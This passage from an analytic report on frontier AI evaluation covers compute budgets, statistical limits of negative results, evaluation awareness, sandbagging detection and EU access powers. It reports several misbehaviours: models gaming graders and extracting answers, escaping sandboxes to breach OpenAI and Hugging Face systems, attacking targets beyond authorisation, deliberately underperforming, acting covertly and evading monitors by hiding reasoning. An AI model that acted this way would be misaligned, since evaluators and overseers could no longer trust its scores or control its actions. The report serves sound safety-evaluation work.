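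A model's token budget has a large effect on its time horizon, the measure of task length that METR used for Sol. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models can complete hacking tasks of roughly 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of roughly 14 hours when given 50 million. Among models of the past year, the growth in time horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a low cap also makes progress look slower than it is. AISI attributes this to task length. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and billions on a week's work, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an earlier AISI study of such simulated networks, raising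 the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no technical skill from the person running the model.

Hacking may be an unusually favourable case because an agent can see whether each step has worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six frontier models on five benchmarks in other fields. They raised the token budgets and let the models submit more than one answer.

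| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain from raised budget (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
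| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

More tokens probably added so little on the software benchmarks because their token budgets were already large. HealthBench had a tiny budget and its score hardly changed either, so more compute does not help everywhere. The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models (±11.0).

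Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, but McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, and a user who cannot tell which one is right gains less. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points without it. The elicitation gap therefore depends partly on how easily a user can check the result. A hacker learns at once whether a break-in worked, whereas someone following a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out that one step was wrong.

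Other studies find limits to how much extra compute helps. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that performance plateaued in longer runs, while parallel attempts helped less than expected because the agents were poor at picking their own best answer. That study did not use compaction, as McFadyen and colleagues did, so its plateau may partly reflect the set-up. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), every agent system kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gains per token eventually shrank. Past that point, an agent may do better with several separate sessions than with one long one, so evaluators also have to decide how to divide tokens between sessions.

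*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and it solved three more. Each of those three solutions cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have ruled them out. Astra solved two of the problems only once in three attempts.

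Epoch spent about $20,000 on the official run and over $220,000 on all attempts. It keeps 3% as the official score because only the official run followed the fixed rules. The test may miss still more capability because it requires proofs in Lean, and a model could find a valid proof but fail to formalise it. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model's proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

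### Further training and later improvements

Further training matters most for models whose weights are public, because anyone can retrain them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared the dangerous capabilities of open models with and without their safeguards. In both families it tested, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, the gap grew with model size. The paper measured these capabilities indirectly, by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones. This overstates the danger if the model knows less about the dangerous subjects. Much of the gap comes from refusals, so testing a version that doesn't refuse would already reveal part of it.

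OpenAI's framework gives fine-tuning as an example of a step to take when the company will release a model's weights. Skipping that step for a closed model is a reasonable way to save effort, since ordinary customers cannot retrain the model freely, but it assumes that nobody steals the weights.

A test result can also go out of date while the model keeps its name. Anthropic gave AISI two successive checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer one solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. Even if the model doesn't change, others can improve its harness, as OpenAI did for Sol. And as prices fall, users can afford larger token budgets than they could when the model was tested.

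### What test settings leave out

AISI's simulated networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside. A success there shows that the model can carry out a long attack, but not that it could break into a company with a competent security team. The test may overstate the danger in this respect, and AISI is adding active defences.

Some test suites no longer have tasks long enough to find the models' limits. In May 2026, AISI's hacking suite had six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the cap low partly because, without it, models fail too rarely for anyone to estimate the task length at which they would start to fail, so a time horizon can't be calculated. If the suite has not changed since, the 14-hour figure for 50 million tokens is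 longer than any task in it and depends on extending a fitted curve.

Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a new version of its software suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

Cheating is harder to correct for, as METR found with Sol in June 2026. In one task, Sol hid an exploit in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests that would grade its work, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness.

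METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, puts Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding these runs leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that provide most of the information. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day. Both 71 and 270 hours are far outside that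 range. METR also thinks the wording of the prompt and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different evaluator might have found a different rate.

When a model uses an exploit to reveal a hidden test suite, the run is no longer a valid measure of its software engineering, but it does show some skill at breaking into systems. An evaluator who records only "failure" loses that evidence.

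### Realism and isolation

A realistic hacking test needs real tools, a network and a model without its usual refusals, and each of these makes an accident more serious. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to Sol, that was running under reduced safeguards.

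The incident exposed a circular problem in test design. To build a sandbox that will hold a model, engineers need to know how good the model is at escaping, which is part of what the test is meant to find out. Earlier scores are only lower bounds, so a sandbox strong enough for the measured capability may be too weak for the actual one.

Human monitoring did not make up for the weak isolation. On June 27 a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents, but staff decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach, and that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' conduct for an outside assessment.

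The break-in showed the models reaching real systems with real owners, which tests on AISI's undefended networks could not show. But it was a single uncontrolled event, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate, and no evaluator could responsibly repeat it.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by cutting the network connection, but this makes the test less realistic. For the Erdős problems, Epoch replaces internet access with an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers that stops at 2022, so its models lack the newest literature that a human mathematician would consult. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* favours a small number of long tests in realistic conditions, with people clearing obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA, that are unrelated to the ability being tested. That is a sensible way to look for the most a model can do, but it suits some subjects better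 than others. An evaluator can safely let a model build and publish an app, but a realistic hacking test needs a target whose owner has agreed to it.

### What a negative result can show

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The 0% result is more reassuring the more runs it is based on.

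Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, an evaluator can rule out every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The highest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, an evaluator can say only that its success rate is probably below 0.99%. If people then use the model for that task a million times, the test result is consistent with up to about 9,900 successes.

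| Runs without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Most successes to expect in a million uses | Cost at $10 a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 451,000 | $50 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 | $3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | $30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $30 million |

The true rate may be zero, and 300 failures are compatible with that. But even the last row leaves substantial risk. At one success per million, the chance of at least one success in a million uses is 63%. To show that this chance is below 5%, an evaluator would need about 58 million runs without a success, which would cost over $580 million at $10 each.

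Many published tests are at the top end of this table. Astra tried most of the remaining Erdős problems two to five times each and failed every time. Five failures on a problem are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, and two failures with up to 78%. This uncertainty matters little in mathematics, where failing to find a proof harms nobody, but an evaluator who saw a model fail five times at a dangerous task would be just as uncertain about its success rate.

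The formula also assumes that future uses resemble the test runs. Three hundred runs with one prompt, one harness and one budget give a bound for that set-up only. An attacker who keeps changing a prompt until something works is not choosing prompts at random from the evaluator's list. Five attempts at each of 60 tasks are also not 300 independent runs, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

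Testers can extrapolate from a small test to estimate rarer risks. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability p of a harmful answer to each query, even for queries that had never produced one, and converted it into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is roughly linear in the score. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to much rarer queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

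An estimate within a factor of ten of the true risk is useful when the alternative is an estimate of zero. But the method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time, and it relies on only ten data points. It needs the least computation when evaluators can see the model's word probabilities, which many outside evaluators cannot. It also assumes that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries.

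Another approach is to search directly for examples of the rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) measures how well different methods generate realistic transcripts in which a model does a specified thing, such as using profanity. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until it has collected genuine examples and then fine-tunes the model on them. But if a behaviour occurs once in a million runs, the baseline needs a million runs on average to find the first example.

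### Margins, stated assumptions and retesting

One response is to set the threshold well below the dangerous level, so that a model triggers the safeguards before it can do serious harm. AISI's figures suggest that if evaluators test with 2.5 million tokens and attackers can use 50 million, the safety margin has to cover a sevenfold difference in time horizon from compute alone, before anyone improves the harness. AISI also finds that newer models gain more from extra compute, so a margin based on last year's models may be too small for this year's. However, a wide margin imposes the safeguards on some models that do not need them.

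Margins have worked when progress was steady. After testing GPT-5, METR set a margin by judging that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose serious risks. Three months later, it checked that margin by testing a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which matched the existing trend. METR had no reliable measurement of Sol to add a margin to.

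Evaluators can also state their assumptions. Another evaluator can check the claim that "the model failed in 300 runs, with this harness and 50 million tokens per run", but no test supports the claim that "the model cannot do this". McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test stopped too early. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, though only for that harness. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the points at which extra compute stops enabling a model to complete new tasks. These practices take little effort and help an expert reader considerably.

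A rule or a headline often needs a single number, and the assumptions behind it tend to get left out. ARC Prize labelled both of Astra's scores clearly. Many news reports still compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made the same comparison.

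Retesting is the best way to deal with improvements after release, because it replaces a guess about future tools with a measurement of current ones. Test results can become outdated quickly, as the Erdős problems show. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. All 68 had been open about two months earlier. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Because the 17 solutions came from various sources and some may not have involved AI, 17 is not a score for any model. But Astra's 3% in September would have been a very poor guide to how many of these problems would soon be solved.

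Each new round of tests costs money. AISI is trying to forecast the results of expensive tests from cheaper runs, but so far lists this as an open question. Retesting helps only if someone can still act on the result. If a later test finds a dangerous ability in a model that a developer serves from its own computers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do neither once the public has downloaded the model's weights, so evaluators have to find the ability before the weights are released.

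## What if a model behaves differently because it is being tested?

Larger budgets, better harnesses and repeated tests reveal more of a model's ability only if the model tries as hard for an evaluator as it would for a customer. Evaluators can no longer assume that it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research in which Astra rarely misbehaved. Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence in either direction. It had only three days with Astra, and the model often remarked that it might be in a test.

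### Why extra runs may not help

Evaluation awareness (recognising a test) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on one) can occur separately. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, or underperform without recognising the test, for example if somebody has trained it to give weak answers on certain subjects.

Ordinary under-elicitation comes from the evaluator's limits, such as a small token budget, and the evaluator can reduce it with more work. But when a model sandbags, its test runs are no longer a fair sample of what it does elsewhere. Suppose a model would succeed at a dangerous task with probability p in ordinary use, but it recognises a share r of its test runs and fails those on purpose. Its success rate in the test is then (1 − r)p. Repeating the test estimates (1 − r)p more precisely, but it cannot distinguish a weak model from a strong one that recognises most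 of its test runs.

With a fair sample, 300 failures in a row would put the success rate p below 0.99%. Here they only put (1 − r)p below 0.99%, so p could be as high as 0.99% / (1 − r).

| Share of test runs the model recognises | Highest success rate in ordinary use that 300 failures allow |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 99% | 99% |
| 100% | No limit |

An evaluator who knew the share was 90% could restore the original bound with ten times as many runs. But nobody can work out the share from the scores, and at 100% no number of runs would help.

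Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave worse in a test than in real use because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also use its knowledge of the test to cheat, which makes it look more capable than it is.

### How often do models recognise a test?

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions in its chain of thought that it may be in a test, which researchers call verbalised awareness. Hobbhahn (2025) reports rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo's research. Some models searched for their grading scripts during tests, looking for files with names like "grader.py".

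Those two figures come from different models, so the jump does not isolate the effect of training. The rate also depends heavily on the test. In another set of Apollo tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are better evidence about training because they follow one model, whose verbalised awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

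Rates of verbalised test awareness have stayed high in 2026. Apollo found it in 41.1% of Astra's runs at the "extra high" reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 at "extra high" was 27.7%. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalises this awareness significantly more than the company's earlier models did.

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, as Li and colleagues did. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. On 746 transcripts, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall.

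This method has an elicitation gap of its own. A fixed list of questions understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model. The source of the "real" transcripts can also change which model appears most aware, because every model judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by OpenAI's or Google's models.

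A model that can answer a direct question may not raise the subject unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly. A model that deliberately underperformed on this test would look unaware, and they say nobody has yet checked for this.

How often a model mentions being tested is only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can register something without writing it down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on the internal activity of six open models. At each model's best layer, the probes separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal on a prompt also barely predicted whether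 the model would mention a test.

Heidari and colleagues' probes may be detecting something simpler than awareness. Their final check compared questions from an honesty benchmark with ordinary chats, which also differ in subject and style. But Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a similar gap in a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with rates of 6.5% for unverbalised awareness and 0.8% for verbalised awareness.

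### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does outside tests. To find out whether recognising tests affects the model's behaviour, an evaluator has to change whether the model believes it is being tested and compare how it behaves.

Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of o3, an OpenAI model, in tests that measured how often it acted covertly. Removing the passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, so the unedited test had understated the problem by nearly half. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%, so awareness of being tested reduced covert actions but did not eliminate them.

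In a related experiment, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some forms of bad behaviour increased.

OpenAI uses a weaker method that needs no editing. Another model reads the chain of thought and looks for what OpenAI calls "oversight gaming", cases where reasoning about graders or monitors seems to have led the model to behave well. OpenAI acknowledges that this method interprets the text and doesn't prove cause. In the test where Astra never attacked beyond its authorised target, OpenAI also found a lot of reasoning about grading. Much of Astra's reasoning was about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which makes its 0% score weaker evidence than the number of runs would suggest.

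Awareness of being tested may sometimes make behaviour worse. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the target is fake, these results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. However, in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. AISI is running further experiments on this.

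Evaluators can also make a test resemble ordinary use as closely as possible. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, left each conversation unchanged, and had Astra and Sol each write a new final turn. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI dropped every task on which either model had voiced such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags, so voiced awareness does not explain the improvement, although unvoiced awareness still could.

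This approach works much better for testing propensity than capability. Staff leave thousands of records of ordinary coding but few requests for help with a biological weapon. Tests of dangerous capability have to include requests that real users seldom make, so these tests are harder to disguise.

### Can evaluators find an ability that a model is hiding?

A model that deliberately underperforms on a test, which is known as sandbagging, might be detectable from its scores if it does so carelessly. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that psychologists use on people who may be faking an impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing gets about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 10 or fewer right is about 1 in 7,000, so a score of 10 suggests that the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But when the small models in this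 study were told to underperform, they favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding correct answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), warns that a capable model could imitate both the score and the answer pattern of a weaker one.

To test other detection methods, researchers need models they know are hiding something. They can use password-locked models, which do badly unless the prompt contains a password, because adding the password shows that the ability is still there. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the red team had to show that each sandbagging model scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the password than without it.

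The red team built both sandbagging models from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and trained them to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker one. One, Cedar, imitated the weaker model on almost all tasks unless its input began with a string of otherwise unused symbols. The other, Oak, did so only on hacking tasks, and its trigger was the number of spaces used to indent the list of tools. To mislead the detectors, the red team also gave Oak and two honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

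| Method | Sandbagging models | Honest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, and odd tool failures in Oak | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points, and helped Cedar less than it helped some honest models | Some irrelevant prompts also raised scores |
| Deception probes | Gave a strong signal on Cedar and none on Oak | Double negatives set the probes off |
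| Training the model not to refuse | No gain | Not a useful comparison |
| Training on one example from another test | Helped with Cedar, but could not unlock a narrow sandbagger such as Oak | The small reference model gained 10 points |
| Training on one correct example from the same test | Raised Cedar above its password-unlocked score, and Oak by about 35 points | One honest model gained 10 points on science questions |

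Before it could train the models, the blue team said it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. It estimated a 25% chance that Cedar was sandbagging, which training raised to 96%. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on hacking tasks, so the Oak result in the last row comes from analysis after the game.

In this game, training the model not to refuse did nothing to reveal an ability behind a password lock. This matters for outside evaluators, who often receive a version of a model that does not refuse.

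The blue team also gave a 95% chance that Yew, an honest model, was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B padded with layers that did nothing, and the blue team had expected a larger model to do better. A model sandbags when it performs below its true ability, which a real evaluator does not know either. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives this as a reason why sandbagging is harder to detect than other misbehaviour.

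The blue team did better in a practice game with simpler models, two of which had been instructed to underperform. It caught one of the two by reading transcripts and accused none of the honest models. Training a model to copy a weaker one leaves fewer clues than instructing it to underperform, and a developer could use such training to fool evaluators.

### What access to the model's internals adds

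White-box methods can test for sandbagging without relying on what the model writes. Probes gave the best evidence about Cedar before any training, and the blue team would have done better if it had trusted them. But it had little reason to, because a probe's score can't be interpreted without knowing what a normal score looks like, and oddities the red team had planted pushed the scores up. Probe performance also varies between models and often fails to carry over from one kind of deception to another, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). The rules also barred the red team from training its models to defeat the probes, which earlier research had shown to be possible.

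Suppressing a model's representation of "this is a test" shows whether awareness affects behaviour, which a probe alone cannot do. But it is an imprecise way to measure capability. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, altering a model's internal activity too strongly made it return empty answers at some settings. A low score after suppression would therefore be much less informative than a higher one, because an evaluator could not be sure whether the model lacked the ability or the intervention had damaged it.

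Further training has the best record of revealing hidden skills, but it can also teach a model new ones. Training on a single example raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while its password raised it by only 13, so the gain from training overstates how much Oak was hiding. Nobody knows how well training would work on a model that was trying to resist it.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to receive model activations by default wherever they might reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. It also wants them to have the same tools for suppressing that awareness that a developer uses internally. Apollo has a financial interest in this because it is paid to test models, but the o3 result supports its case. However, it goes beyond the evidence when it asks evaluators to assume that awareness always materially distorts black-box results.

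Theoretical work in cryptography shows that a dishonest trainer could plant some behaviours that no practical amount of querying would find, and that in some kinds of model even full inspection of the weights would not reveal them. These proofs do not imply that such behaviours arise by accident.

### How strong is the evidence that models sandbag unprompted?

Sceptics can fairly reply that most of this evidence is artificial. Researchers trained Cedar and Oak to underperform. In *Propensities Please*, the prompt told the model that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead developers to modify it, so it should covertly underperform. Taylor and colleagues say that basic monitoring would probably catch current models if they sandbagged. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without prompting.

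Sceptics can also point out that developers reward models for success at coding and mathematics, so a model that held back on those tasks during training would lose reward. This argument is weaker for weapons-related knowledge, because safety training discourages models from displaying it.

Some models have deliberately underperformed on tests without being told to. Apollo has reported since late 2024 that several models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would do this on capability tests in scenarios built to give them a reason. Testers also saw occasional sandbagging in GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026. None of this establishes that a released model has hidden a dangerous ability from its evaluators.

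A model can have hidden abilities without scheming, and this is a better reply to the sceptics than saying that successful sandbagging looks exactly like inability. A developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge and only suppress it, or train away open refusals and leave the model giving subtly worse answers. Taylor and colleagues list both as ways sandbagging could arise by mistake. It is true that nobody should expect to see successful sandbagging, but this would be equally true if no model had ever sandbagged, so it is not evidence that models do.

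On present evidence, a low score on a dangerous-capability test is much more likely to come from a small budget or a poor harness than from deliberate underperformance. But this judgement relies heavily on reading models' written reasoning, and that reasoning is becoming harder to read. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests when instructed to, without OpenAI's sandbagging monitors detecting it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that such findings come mostly from tests that push the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol.

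Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than Sol does, and telling it about a monitor can make it write less. It can do more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien urges policymakers to make sure that humans can still read model reasoning. Otherwise, evaluators will lose their main source of evidence on whether a model is holding back.

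## What can governments see, and what can they compel?

METR and Apollo Research see only as much of a model as its developer agrees to show them. A government can order a developer to grant access, and the European Union has had wide powers to do so since August 2026. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had no power to order access, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, while the EU's agencies did not test a Mythos model until September.

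### How the EU waited for Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it let a small group of mainly American companies use a preview to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, but it did not put the model on sale. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI* (Schaefer, 2026) describes how this left European banks, software companies and governments unable to test their defences against the model. AISI was the only European authority that had tested it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

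At this stage the European Commission, the EU's executive, could only ask for access. The EU's AI Act had placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. By mid-May, its officials had met Anthropic four or five times without getting the model. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided the question. OpenAI, meanwhile, had offered the Commission its hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, on its own initiative.

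Lucilla Sioli directs the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission. On May 6 she told the European Parliament that Anthropic would fall under her jurisdiction on August 2, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Until then, she could only hope that Anthropic would honour the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which it had signed.

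Anthropic was also not entirely free to share Mythos. The White House opposed giving it to more organisations, on security grounds. On June 1, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Claude Fable, a model it had already released widely. On July 1 the Commission confirmed that ENISA had been invited but still had no access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Even if the Commission could have issued an order, it would probably have achieved little then, because Anthropic would have had to break US law to obey it.

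ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version, by September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency waited five months from Anthropic's first announcement. ENISA got OpenAI's Astra about a week after its release. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos ENISA received. Testing a version with its safeguards switched on could make the model look much weaker than it is.

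The Commission has not said whether its new powers had anything to do with the outcome. Access came about a month after the powers took effect, which fits the view that the law worked. But Anthropic had issued its invitation two months before it faced any penalty. And in September the two companies were subject to the same law, yet one took a week and the other took months. The difference probably owes more to US export policy and to each company's willingness than to anything in the AI Act. An EU official who spoke anonymously admitted that the problem could recur, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

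### The powers in force since August 2026

The Commission's first tool is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it require a developer to provide documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request must state its purpose and a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.

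If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, either to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the EU's panel of scientific advisers. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The AI Act mentions access through an API, the interface that software developers use to query a model, and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, is much more specific. Access may extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer must not impose technical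 limits that obstruct a proper evaluation.

The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This matters for later tests as well as the current one, because a developer that could read the evaluators' prompts could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would lose its value.

These rights are broader than any that an outside evaluator is publicly known to have received, and they exceed the highest access level that Charnock and colleagues proposed. On paper, the regulation removes the first obstacle in the inspection example, lack of access, but it does not address weak elicitation or a model that recognises the test.

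| Power | What the Commission can do | Condition or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information request | Require documents and answers about compliance | Yields only what the developer knows or has recorded |
| Model evaluation | Test the model, with access up to weights and source code | Information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Interim measure | Keep a model off the EU market before formal proceedings begin | Urgent risk of serious damage and a first-sight case that the developer broke the Act |
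| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit or end the model's availability in the EU | In Regnier's words, "extreme cases" |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

Under the limit on fines given in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face at most €600 million. If the Commission had only a 15% chance of detecting a breach, as in the inspection example, the expected fine would be at most €90 million. A company in a close race might well pay that for a few months' lead.

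The interim measure is the most useful of these powers for an enforcer with incomplete information. The Commission can act on a prima facie finding of infringement, so it can stop a release before it has finished measuring a capability. But it still needs some evidence, which the developer will usually hold.

The rules on experts may be harder to satisfy than they look. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The organisations with the most practice at testing frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, gained it by working with developers, so their independence is the most likely to be doubted. The Commission has some discretion, because the regulation does not ban these ties outright.

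### What "appropriate" access means

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to bring in outside testers themselves. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which contains most of the detail. The Code is voluntary. The European Commission describes it in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as an adequate way to show compliance, and a company that does not sign must show compliance another way.

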